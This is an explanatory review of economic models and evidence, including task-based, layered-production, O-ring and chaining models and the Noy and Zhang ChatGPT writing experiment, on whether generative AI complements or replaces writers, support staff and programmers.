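# Does generative AI assist workers or replace them? Evidence from writing, customer service and programming

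## What "complement" and "substitute" mean when a worker uses AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. It became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Writers, customer service staff and programmers spend much of the working day producing words or code, so these tools reached their work early. Some of the tools are AI assistants, which suggest text, code or answers to a person who decides what to use, and others are AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks themselves while a person supervises or checks afterwards.

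Economists call AI a complement to a worker when using it raises the value of what the worker adds, and a substitute when the same result needs less of that worker's labor. AI complements a programmer who takes on harder projects because it writes the routine code. It substitutes for a copywriter when a shop stops commissioning product descriptions and gets them from a chatbot.

### Who expects AI to complement people, and who doubts it

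A common reading of the early evidence is that generative AI first complements people in work that needs contextual judgement, human supervision and someone accountable for the result. Contextual judgement means making good decisions using knowledge of a particular case, customer or project that isn't in the request.

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff note of the International Monetary Fund, rates occupations by exposure, meaning the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities the job requires, and by how far the job's social, ethical and physical setting shields it from displacement. The measure of shielding comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023). Judges are highly exposed, because AI handles legal text well, but also well shielded, because society is unlikely for now to leave rulings to unsupervised AI. Clerks and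 telemarketers are highly exposed and poorly shielded. In the average advanced economy, 27 per cent of employment is in exposed jobs that are well shielded and 33 per cent is in exposed jobs that are not. Where a job requires a person to supervise AI, Cazzaniga and colleagues expect productivity to rise, increasing wages and demand for the people already doing the job.

This is a forecast based on the characteristics of occupations. It ranks jobs against one another and does not use data on what employers did. Cazzaniga and colleagues also expect the protection to change as AI makes fewer errors, which is why the word "first" in the claim matters.

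Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, reach a similar view by considering reliability. A tool that works alone has to be close to flawless almost all the time, but one that advises an expert can be useful even if it is often wrong, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. They therefore expect AI to do better as a collaborator than on its own in most work that depends on judgement. Yet they think AI will likely automate many core roles in customer service, coding and writing, the occupations that most of the evidence below comes from. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, emphasize accountability instead, arguing that liability, compliance and physical safety limit replacement even where the technology would allow it.

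Some people use "complement" to describe a goal for AI. When a group of economists published a call to action in July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted one of its organisers, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, as wanting to guide AI "to complement humans rather than simply imitate them". His call for guidance implies that AI will not necessarily complement workers without it.

Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives an example that complicates the claim. The council had a staff of about 35 and advised the president on economic questions, work that required context and responsibility. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. He admits that he offers almost no data. But if he is right, AI would complement the ten and replace the rest, within one office whose work is mostly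 judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* argues more generally that when AI makes prediction easier, human judgement gains value in some tasks and loses it in others.

Economists are split. In June 2026, 16 of them gave the Wall Street Journal their forecasts, according to MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). Chandar, who sat on the panel, reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a gain. The same five, including Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, expected AI to replace workers more than complement them. So Acemoglu thinks that AI could be a good collaborator but will mostly replace people. These views are consistent because he and his co-authors hold that firms currently see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it. Chandar was thinking about fifty years ahead, and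 expects fewer people to work mainly because they will be rich enough not to need to. Panellists who gave the same answer may therefore have had quite different futures in mind.

People also disagree about timing. A chart from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, groups prominent commentators by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and by how strongly they expect new jobs to form. It places Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among "the patient", and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, among "the alarmed".

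*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) suggests that AI can complement workers at first and substitute for them later. The paper followed freelancers on an online platform from May 2022 to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, translators lost work and earnings, while web developers gained both. The paper explains both results with a model of competing freelancers, in which AI takes part of the market away from people but also lowers the cost of the work they still do. The lower cost matters more until AI reaches an inflection point, so each improvement helps freelancers up to that point and hurts them after it.

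They tested this with the step from ChatGPT 3.5 to the stronger 4.0, adding eleven more freelance markets. As the model predicts, gains turned into losses in some markets, but losses didn't turn into gains in any. The test covers only two releases, and freelance contracts end far more easily than jobs do, so the pattern may be slower or weaker among employees. Still, evidence of losses turning into gains could refute the complement-first claim.

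### Three questions about one support centre

Disputes about whether AI complements workers often treat three questions as one: whether the tool replaces effort within a task, whether the human still improves the result, and whether the employer needs fewer people. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

*The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes a company where about 1,300 technical support staff received an AI assistant. The assistant proposed replies during live conversations, and the staff could use, adapt or reject them.

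The assistant replaced effort by supplying wording and technical answers that staff would otherwise have had to find, and they resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour on average. The result is typical of simple tasks, where AI often looks more like a substitute for human effort than a complement to skill, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)*.

It is harder to tell whether the human still improved the result. That would require comparing a person using the assistant with the assistant alone, and here a person was involved in every reply. Brynjolfsson and Li could only compare staff who had the assistant with staff who didn't. The least skilled fifth gained up to 35 per cent, while the most skilled fifth gained almost nothing and the quality of some of their conversations fell slightly. The system had learned from successful conversations, so it passed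 the habits of the best staff to the newest. This made an hour of a novice's work more valuable and experienced workers' know-how less scarce.

Acemoglu and colleagues call such tools expertise-levelling and consider their effect on workers ambiguous, since newcomers gain while incumbents face more competition. The economist Joshua Gans objects that schools level expertise too, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. More broadly, he argues that no one can reliably judge in advance which tools will favour workers.

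The employer may have needed fewer people, since 88 could now clear a queue that used to take 100. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* states the general rule that when people become more productive at the same tasks, fewer of them can do the same amount of work. But the centre might instead shorten its waiting times, answer questions it used to turn away or take on another client's customers. We can't tell which from the number of issues resolved per hour.

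### The task view of work

Most labour economists now think of work as a set of tasks to connect the effort a tool saves with the number of jobs. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) sets out the standard version, which orders every task in the economy from simplest to most complex, at positions from N − 1 to N. Machines can do the tasks up to some position I, and only people can do those above it. If firms use machines wherever they can, people are left with the tasks from I to N, a range of length N − I.

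Automation pushes I upwards and shortens that stretch, which is called displacement. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more and demand rises for the tasks that people still perform. This is the productivity effect. New, more complex tasks in which people start with an advantage can also appear at the top of the row, pushing N upwards and lengthening the stretch again.

In a support centre, AI might handle password resets. If that makes support cheaper, the company might offer more of it and need more people to handle billing disputes. People also have to write the articles the AI draws on and review its answers, where review means checking, correcting and approving what AI has produced.

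With the amount of capital fixed, automation in this model lowers employment and labour's share of income, and it may lower wages. New tasks have the opposite effects. Over the long run, the creation of new tasks can keep pace with automation, because automation makes human work cheaper and so weakens the incentive to automate further. But if machines stay cheap enough relative to wages, every task in the model is eventually automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare that outcome to what happened to horses after the engine. Their hope for people depends on humans having an advantage in new and complex tasks, an assumption that would be weaker if AI learned new tasks quickly.

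New tasks have had large effects on wages in the past. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. Relative to other groups, wages fell by 12 per cent in groups that lost 10 per cent of their tasks to automation, and rose by 8.5 per cent in groups that gained 10 per cent in new tasks. These figures describe computers and robots, so they show how large the effects of automation and new tasks can be, but not which of the two generative AI will strengthen. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo also warn against assuming that "augmenting" technology is always good for workers. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, but if customers want little more drilling at the lower price, the driller's wage can fall.

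It also matters which tasks are automated. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT, whose research Wladawsky-Berger summarises, give the example of proofreaders. Digital typesetting removed the dull task of comparing printed proofs with manuscripts, and the remaining work was closer to editing and needed more expertise. Wages rose but employment fell, so the technology was a complement for the proofreaders who stayed, even though there were fewer of them.

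### From productivity to staffing

When people remain necessary for every unit of output, the size of these effects follows from a model in the economist James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). Let A be output per hour of work, w the hourly wage and p the price. If labour is the only cost and competition passes every saving on to customers, then p = w/A. If customers buy a quantity D(p), the hours of labour needed are L = D(p)/A.

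The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If e is constant, D(p) is proportional to p^(−e), which is proportional to A^e when the wage is unchanged. Dividing by A shows that the number of staff changes in proportion to A^(e−1). As A rises, employment therefore grows if e is above 1, stays the same if e is 1, and shrinks if e is below 1.

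In this example, a centre has 100 agents and productivity rises by 15 per cent, so A = 1.15. The left-hand column of figures below applies the formula as it stands. The other two columns relax its assumptions and treat the tool as free.

| Elasticity of demand | Staff needed if labour is the only cost and customers get the savings | Staff needed if labour is half the cost and customers get the savings | Staff needed if the employer keeps the savings |
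|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93 | 90 | 87 |
| 1 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| 2 | 115 | 100 | 87 |

The same tool, with the same gain per person, can leave the centre with anywhere from 87 to 115 staff. In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the distinction between automating and augmenting makes sense only if everything else in the economy stays the same, because a labour-saving tool can raise employment if cheaper output attracts enough new buyers.

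He is right about the cases Bessen's model covers, but Bessen explicitly leaves out the case in which a machine replaces human labour completely. Once an AI agent handles entire conversations with nobody checking, an increase in the number of conversations does not bring the staff back.

Customer support is probably near the bottom of the table. Callers seldom pay for a call; its cost is part of the price of whatever they bought. If support makes up 5 per cent of a product's cost, a 15 per cent productivity gain lowers the product's price by less than 1 per cent, and even at an elasticity of 2 the centre would need only about 88 people. Shorter waits might lead more customers to contact support, which would partly offset the fall in staffing. Custom software may be different if many firms want their own program but cannot afford one.

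The elasticity of demand also changes over time. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more workers. Later, people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts raised sales only slightly. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports explain part of the drop. Bessen finds that employment in steel and cars rose and fell in a similar way. An occupation could therefore go from growth to decline because its customers already have most of what they want, even if AI never reaches the inflection point that Qiao and colleagues describe.

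### What the study designs can measure

Most of the evidence on A comes from experiments. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets the tool. With enough people, the two groups are similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so any later difference in output beyond what chance would produce is due to the tool.

Many employers will not assign software at random but do introduce it team by team. In these staggered rollouts, researchers compare the change in output among teams that already have the tool with the change over the same weeks among teams still waiting for it. Brynjolfsson and Li relied on such a rollout. The comparison is sound only if output in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If a manager gives the tool first to teams that are already improving, it will look more effective than it is.

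One trial can estimate both the effect of access to a tool and the effect of using it. The effect of access is the average difference between everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. The effect of use is the larger effect on those who used the tool because they were offered it. Researchers calculate it by dividing the effect of access by the difference between the two groups in the share of people who use the tool. Suppose access raises output by 6 per cent, 60 per cent of the people offered the tool use it, and 20 per cent of the others use it through private accounts. The effect of use is then 6 / (0.60 − 0.20), or 15 per cent. This assumes that the offer changes output only through use, which fails if, say, the company trains people in better working methods at the same time. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the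 effect of access, while someone asking what the tool does for people who choose to use it needs the effect of use.

None of these designs can reveal job losses or gains if the employer holds staffing fixed during the study. Such a trial estimates A, but it can't show how many more customers a lower price would bring, whether the employer would lower the price, or what the company would do when someone resigns. Firms often shrink by leaving vacancies open, and the applicants they turn away belong to neither group in the trial. To measure changes in employment, researchers have to follow payrolls and job advertisements across many firms for years, during which interest rates, overseas hiring and business conditions also change.

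## Economic models in which human review limits what AI can add

Bessen's formula links the number of staff to finished output per hour. Most AI tools speed up one stage of the work, such as writing code or drafting a reply, and the result still has to go through the later stages. There are several recent models of how much of the speedup carries through to the finished product, and in most of them this depends on how much human review the AI's output needs.

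### Layers of production

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe software as a stack of six layers. Programmers write lines of code and combine them into files. They save related changes to files as commits and group commits into pull requests, which are proposals to merge the changes into the shared code. Pull requests add up to projects, and projects lead to releases, the versions that users can install.

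Every layer above the first needs two inputs: the output of the layer below, x, and new effort, e, spent on checking, coordinating and deciding. The layer's output is

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here α is the weight on the input from the level below. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

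AI enters through the effort term:

e = Bp + min(a, φh).

The programmer spends p hours producing output directly and h hours reviewing AI output. B is the factor by which AI speeds up direct work, a is the amount of AI output, and φ is the amount of AI output that one hour of review can clear. "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. Suppose an agent opens 40 pull requests in a day, and a programmer has four hours for review and clears five an hour. Then min(40, 20) = 20, and the other 20 pull requests add nothing to the day's output. A faster agent wouldn't increase output either, but code that took half as long to check would double it.

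The model separates three ways of using AI. In augmentation, B is above 1, so a person still does the work but gets more done per hour. In partial automation, φ is above zero but finite, so AI does the work and a person must review it. Full automation is the limit as φ grows without bound, where review takes no time, min(a, φh) becomes a, and the layer needs no people.

Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, augments only the first layer. Agents that work alongside the programmer partly automate lines and files, and augment the next two layers. Agents that work alone can produce everything up to a finished pull request. In the model, a person never mixes direct work and review within one layer, because they spend each hour on whichever yields more. If AI costs nothing to run, the choice depends on how B compares with φ.

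### How much of a gain gets through

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by A, and nobody changes the effort they put in above it. (In Bessen's formula A stood for the whole product; here it is the gain at one layer.) The output of the next layer then rises by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ).

θ is the percentage by which the layer's output rises when the input from below rises by one per cent, measured before the gain.

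This example uses θ = 0.5 and a tenfold gain, A = 10. If σ = 0.25, then ρ = −3 and 10^(−3) is 0.001. The bracket is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 = 0.5005, and raising it to the power −1/3 gives 1.26. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and the square root of 10 is 3.16. The bracket is 2.08, and squaring it gives 4.3. The tenfold gain therefore adds 26 per cent when σ = 0.25 and 330 per cent when σ = 2.

| Gain in the layer below (A) | Gain in the next layer, σ = 0.25 | Gain in the next layer, σ = 1 | Gain in the next layer, σ = 2 |
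|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.26 | 10 | 30.25 |
| without limit | 1.26 | without limit | without limit |

The values in the σ = 0.25 column never exceed 1.26 because ρ is negative. As A grows, A^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving (1 − θ)^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. Doubling the code gets most of the way to that limit.

The formula also gives the effort the upper layer needs to produce the same output as before, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. With ten times as much code and σ = 0.25, the upper layer still needs 79 per cent of its old effort, and adding more code barely lowers that figure. With σ = 2, a fourfold increase in code is enough to make reviewers unnecessary. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.25 when they fitted the model to records of programmers using autocomplete, though they call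 the production function "highly stylized".

Gains shrink again at every further layer. With θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 throughout, a tenfold gain in lines of code becomes 26 per cent more files, 10 per cent more commits and, after five layers, about 1 per cent more releases. Gains also shrink when AI and human effort are substitutes (σ = 2), where the tenfold gain ends as 14 per cent more releases, so a shrinking gain doesn't by itself show that the two are complements. With complements, most of the loss occurs at the first step up.

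So the stage at which a tool is used matters as much as how powerful it is. With the same numbers, a tool that produces 10 per cent more pull requests raises releases by about 2 per cent, twice the rise from the tenfold gain in lines of code. Agents that open pull requests themselves could therefore increase releases more than tools that only speed up typing, even if the agents write no better code.

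### When the qualities of tasks multiply

The layered model applies the older weak-link argument to a single production process. If every step is essential, the weakest one limits the result, no matter how much the others improve. The economist Michael Kremer gave the argument its best-known form in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

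*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to one person's job. The job consists of n tasks, and its output is the product of the tasks' qualities. The worker has h hours, and the quality of a task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. A machine can take over a task at a fixed quality q, which leaves the worker more time for the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

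If each hour adds b to a task's quality, a worker who splits h hours evenly across all n tasks produces (bh/n)^n. If machines do k of the tasks at quality q, the worker can spend h/(n − k) hours on each remaining task, and output is q^k × (bh/(n − k))^(n − k).

A hypothetical copywriter has eight hours for four tasks: researching the product, drafting the text, checking its claims and settling the wording with the client. Each hour adds 0.5 to the quality of a task. The machines work at quality 1, the same quality the copywriter reached on each task without them.

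| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | none | none | 1 |

The machines do no task better than the copywriter did, yet output quadruples. On the first task, a machine's quality could be as low as 0.42, less than half the copywriter's, without reducing output.

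If the machines improve while the copywriter keeps only the last task, output is 4q³ with the copywriter and q⁴ without. The difference is the most the firm would pay to keep the copywriter, assuming the machines cost nothing and the price of copy stays the same. It is 3 when q is 1, 16 when q is 2, 27 when q is 3 and zero when q is 4. The copywriter's value rises ninefold before falling to zero, and wages recorded only up to q = 3 would not show that the fall was coming.

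Gans describes the same danger more cautiously in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He writes that once full automation is credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker contributes more while the firm's alternative to the worker improves. A reader of Alex Imas's newsletter post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, which sets out the algebra of the O-ring model, put the model's implication for white-collar workers more bluntly: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

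The post also gives a reason to expect AI to hurt some workers more than others. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task. If the job contains 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm saves some of that person's time. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. Firms therefore have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks, and the post gives truck driving and warehouse picking as examples. By this reasoning, a support agent who does little but reset passwords is more likely to be replaced than a programmer who also talks to clients and plans the system, even if AI could do the same share of tasks in both jobs. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up a job's automatable tasks, overstate how many people AI will displace where tasks depend on one another.

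The focus mechanism has some historical support. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) reconstruct the work of weavers in nineteenth-century American cotton mills. As machines took over many of the weavers' tasks, mills gave each weaver more looms, so her skill at the remaining tasks, such as mending broken threads, affected more cloth. New weavers quadrupled their hourly output in about a year, and weavers' real pay rose substantially over the century. In modern job advertisements, Bessen and colleagues found that after a burst of hiring software developers, firms asked for more skills and offered higher pay, both in jobs that required a degree and in jobs that didn't. Manual jobs showed some displacement. These firms were adopting ordinary business software, which left plenty of tasks for people, so we can't infer from the study what happens when few tasks remain.

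The numerical case also makes the generous assumption that quality rises for as long as the copywriter keeps polishing. Few clients would notice the difference between a product description that took four hours and one that took eight. Once quality levels off, the freed hours are valuable only if the copywriter uses them to write more descriptions, so their value again depends on how many descriptions customers will buy.

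### Why firms may automate in jumps

In the O-ring model, automating one task changes what the firm gains by automating the next, so firms may adopt several tools at once even if AI improves gradually. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the cost of checking AI output can also cause sudden jumps in adoption.

In one model, production is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, repeating the attempt until it succeeds. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, called an AI chain, and the person checks only the end product. If one attempt and its check take t minutes and AI succeeds with probability p, a single step takes t/p minutes on average. A chain of three such steps takes t/p³ minutes on average because all three must succeed in the same attempt, but the person checks once per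 attempt instead of once per step.

Suppose a support agent handles a refund request by finding the order, deciding whether the refund rules cover it, and writing the reply. Each AI attempt, whether at one step or all three, takes five minutes of the agent's time to set up and check, and AI gets each step right 90% of the time. A single step therefore takes an average of 5.6 minutes with AI. The agent can make the refund decision unaided in five minutes but is slower than AI at the other two steps. If the firm chose the faster option for each step separately, the agent would make the decision and the whole request would take 16 minutes. If AI does all three steps before the agent checks the result, the request takes an average of 5/0.729, or 6.9 minutes. Giving AI the decision saves time even though the agent is faster at it, because having the agent make it would require an extra check of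 AI's work.

At lower reliability the result reverses. If AI gets each step right half the time, the chain takes 40 minutes and the divided version takes 25. The two take equal time at a success rate of about 0.62. Below that rate people keep making the refund decision, and above it the firm hands all three steps to AI at once. If AI improved from 0.5 to 0.6, people would still make every refund decision, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the job was safe.

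The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. Demirer, Horton and colleagues compare two jobs with the same mix of easy and hard steps in different orders. Each step takes 5 units of time by hand, or 1 with AI if AI succeeds, which it always does on the easy steps and one time in ten on the hard ones. With 20 steps, the job takes 60 units if easy and hard steps alternate and 51 if the easy ones come first, because a single chain then covers all ten easy steps in 1 unit. Preparing a lecture groups the easy steps together, while tutoring scatters them, because finding material alternates with reading a student's reactions. Demirer, Horton and colleagues suspect that AI will enter tutoring, if at all, by taking over the whole session. A live support call has a similar structure, so the same could happen there.

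In another of their examples, an expert's job is unaffected by improvements in AI until the firm crosses such a threshold, then disappears in a single reorganisation. A process has a short, difficult step that needs an expert and a long, easy step that doesn't. While AI quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.25, the firm employs two people and uses no AI, at a cost of 18. Between 0.25 and 0.77, AI helps with the easy step and the cost falls to 12.5. Above 0.77, the firm chains both steps together under the supervision of one low-skilled worker, and the cost drops towards 2 as quality approaches 1. The firm stops using the expert even though AI at the 0.77 threshold gets the difficult step right only about one time in five, because repeated attempts cost little when a low-skilled worker runs them.

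Some evidence suggests that firms and workers use AI in chains of consecutive steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined official American descriptions of occupations with Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude. The steps done with AI were next to one another more often than expected by chance. Occupations used AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered. Similar steps were more likely to be done with AI in occupations where the neighbouring steps were too. However, the order of the steps came from a language model, so the result depends on the model having described the workflows correctly.

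### What the employer doesn't know about its staff

All these models let the firm assign any task to anyone. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2025) considers a firm that doesn't know which tasks its workers find burdensome. In this model, two tasks are substitutes if automating one makes the other cheaper to staff, and complements if automating one can make the other more expensive to staff.

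In a hypothetical support centre that handles billing disputes and technical faults, some staff find disputes draining and others find faults tedious, but the manager can't tell them apart. People who feel overloaded burn out or leave, so the manager must keep each person's workload, as that person experiences it, below some limit. Asking staff won't work, because anyone can get a lighter load by exaggerating. The best the manager can do is offer a menu of bundles, each with a set number of disputes and faults, designed so that people do best by choosing the bundle meant for them.

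If the manager knows staff preferences fairly well, the two kinds of work are substitutes. When machines take over the faults, the people who handled them become available for disputes, so disputes become cheaper to staff and every group of workers is worth less to the firm. If the manager knows little, assignments must also keep people from gaining by misstating their preferences. To give someone more disputes, the manager may have to give them more faults too, so the two kinds of work can become complements. Valenzuela-Stookey proves that in this case some increases in automation make one of the tasks more expensive to staff and raise what every group of workers is worth to the firm. Some groups end up with more of both tasks.

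Workers can gain from automation for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities. The proof covers two kinds of task, and its basic version fixes the workforce and wages, so the added value stays with the firm. The main conclusions carry over when several firms compete for staff. Nobody has measured how large the employer's gap in knowledge about agents' preferences is in a real support centre, and it may not last. An employer with detailed records of how each agent copes with each kind of call would know more about those preferences, which would move it closer to the case in which automation makes staff less valuable.

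### When the models predict replacement

In the layered model, AI replaces all the people in a layer when its output no longer needs review. People in the layers above stay necessary as long as σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, more output from below can make up for missing review, as might happen if an agent could write fifty versions of a program and automatic tests could pick out a good one. In the chain model, the conditions for replacement are weaker. AI has to be reliable across a run of neighbouring steps, and a less skilled person has to be able to check the final result. In the O-ring model, the risk of replacement is greatest when a job has few tasks left. In all three models, the number of staff also depends on demand, as in Bessen's formula.

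Total wages may start to fall before machines can do every task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over a growing share of tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the work people can.) At first nearly all the gains go to labour, because labour is scarce and machines are plentiful. Total wages then peak and fall while output keeps growing, even though people still do some tasks, because ever fewer tasks are left for the same number of workers. In the O-ring example, the copywriter's value also peaks before full automation, but there it falls because the machine is catching up with the copywriter on the last task.

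A Yale model that Fortune (2026) describes covers a later stage, when AI can do all the work essential for growth. In the model, skills still have value, equal to the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Average wages are higher than before, but labour's share of income is smaller, and people do the work that isn't important enough to spend computing power on.

The most important assumption in the layered model is that people don't move their effort between layers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang hold effort fixed in every later layer because the full problem has no simple solution, and they call this a significant simplification. Suppose one programmer divides the day equally between two layers, writing and reviewing, with θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. Output rises to 1.26 times its original level if the hours stay fixed, and to 2.03 times if the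 programmer moves most of the writing time to review. Output still has a ceiling when hours can move, but at 2.52 times the original level it is far higher than with fixed hours. The formula therefore understates what a firm can gain once it has reorganised.

Firms can redraw jobs as well as move hours. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that the most expert job can then survive while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. The opposite happened in the chain example, where the low-skilled worker stayed and the expert did not. Which of them stays depends on whether checking the AI's work takes expertise.

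The models also assume that review is reliable. In the chain model, a checker recognises every failure, however difficult the step. In the expert example, the firm switches to the low-skilled supervisor when the chain comes out right in about one attempt in six. If that supervisor missed one wrong result in ten, a third of the approved results would be wrong. That error rate would give the firm a reason to keep the expert, so the model probably sets the threshold for replacement too low where mistakes are hard to spot.

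The layered model understates what AI can add when it counts unreviewed output as worthless. A firm can publish a product description or send a refund email without review and accept some mistakes. Whether this is profitable depends on what the mistakes cost, and a misworded product description may cost the firm almost nothing.

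## Experiments on writing and office work

An early experiment on writing compared people using AI with the AI working alone, and its graders could not detect anything the people had added. Brynjolfsson and Li could not make that comparison in their study of support staff.

### Professional writing with ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers, and had worked in their occupation for about ten years on average. The experiment ran from 27 January to 21 February 2023 and used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

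Each participant did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled work in their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* gives another example, a plan for choosing which customers a company should send push notifications to. Between the two tasks, half the participants, chosen at random, signed up for ChatGPT, got some guidance and were told they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor that almost none of them used. Both groups therefore had the inconvenience of creating an account, and the first task showed how well each person wrote without help.

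Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for the quality of their work. Most got a dollar for each point that graders gave them, and some got another three dollars for a grade of 6 or 7. The graders were experienced workers from the same occupations who did not know which texts ChatGPT had helped to write. Three graders marked each text from 1 to 7, and their own pay depended partly on agreeing with one another. Even so, the correlation between two graders' marks for the same text was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single grade is therefore not very reliable, though averages over hundreds of texts are more so.

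The control group took 27 minutes over the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40 per cent) less, and its work scored 18 per cent higher, averaging about 4.5 against 3.8. These are the effects of having access to ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang found that 80 per cent of the people they offered it to used it, as did 10 to 20 per cent of the control group. Dividing the 11 minutes by this gap of 60 to 70 percentage points gives an estimate that using ChatGPT saved roughly 16 to 18 minutes, well over half the time the task normally took.

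People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points and saved about ten minutes. Those who had done well kept their high grades and saved about as much time. In the control group, a person's first grade predicted the second fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT the correlation fell to 0.14, so how well someone wrote unaided was a much weaker predictor of the quality of the work they handed in.

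More people dropped out of the ChatGPT group (11 per cent) than out of the control group (6 per cent), which could make the tool look better than it is if those who left had struggled with it. Noy and Zhang reran the analysis under pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts and still found large effects. They also required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so that any difference in grades would come from the tool and not from effort. Grades in this group rose by a similar amount, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

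### Did the writers improve ChatGPT's text?

In their March 2023 working paper, Noy and Zhang predicted that if ChatGPT complemented writers' skills, participants would spend considerable time editing its answers or prompt it repeatedly in the hope of a higher grade. Their submissions would also score higher than ChatGPT's raw output, which Noy and Zhang gave to the graders for comparison.

Noy and Zhang found little evidence that participants improved on ChatGPT's answers. Of the participants offered ChatGPT, 68 per cent said they had submitted its first answer unedited. After pasting in a large block of text, participants stayed active on the task for an average of only three minutes. Those who stayed longer got no better grades, and people using ChatGPT scored no higher than ChatGPT did alone, even when a high grade earned an extra three dollars. Noy and Zhang concluded that the tool mostly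 substituted for workers' effort and did little to complement their skills. They warned that this could reduce demand for workers and benefit owners of capital at workers' expense.

The version that appeared in *Science* four months later had a few more participants and a more cautious interpretation.

| | Working paper, March 2023 | Published article, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
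| Time saved on the second task | 37 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited | 68 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Edited the answer before submitting | no figure | 53 per cent |
| Effect of longer editing on grades | none found | none found |
| Grades compared with raw ChatGPT output | no higher | no higher |
| Reading of the result | mostly substitutes for effort | "not obvious" whether it displaces or augments |

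Although the unedited share fell by half between the two versions of the study, the evidence on editing barely changed. Participants who said they had edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting, and most were active for two minutes or less. Noy and Zhang read the texts and found that most of the changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. Both versions therefore support the conclusion that the human did not improve the result in this experiment.

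The published article is more cautious because ChatGPT also let people finish much faster, which an employer might use to sell more writing at a lower price. That demand would affect how many writers the employer needs, but it doesn't change the finding about what the writers contributed.

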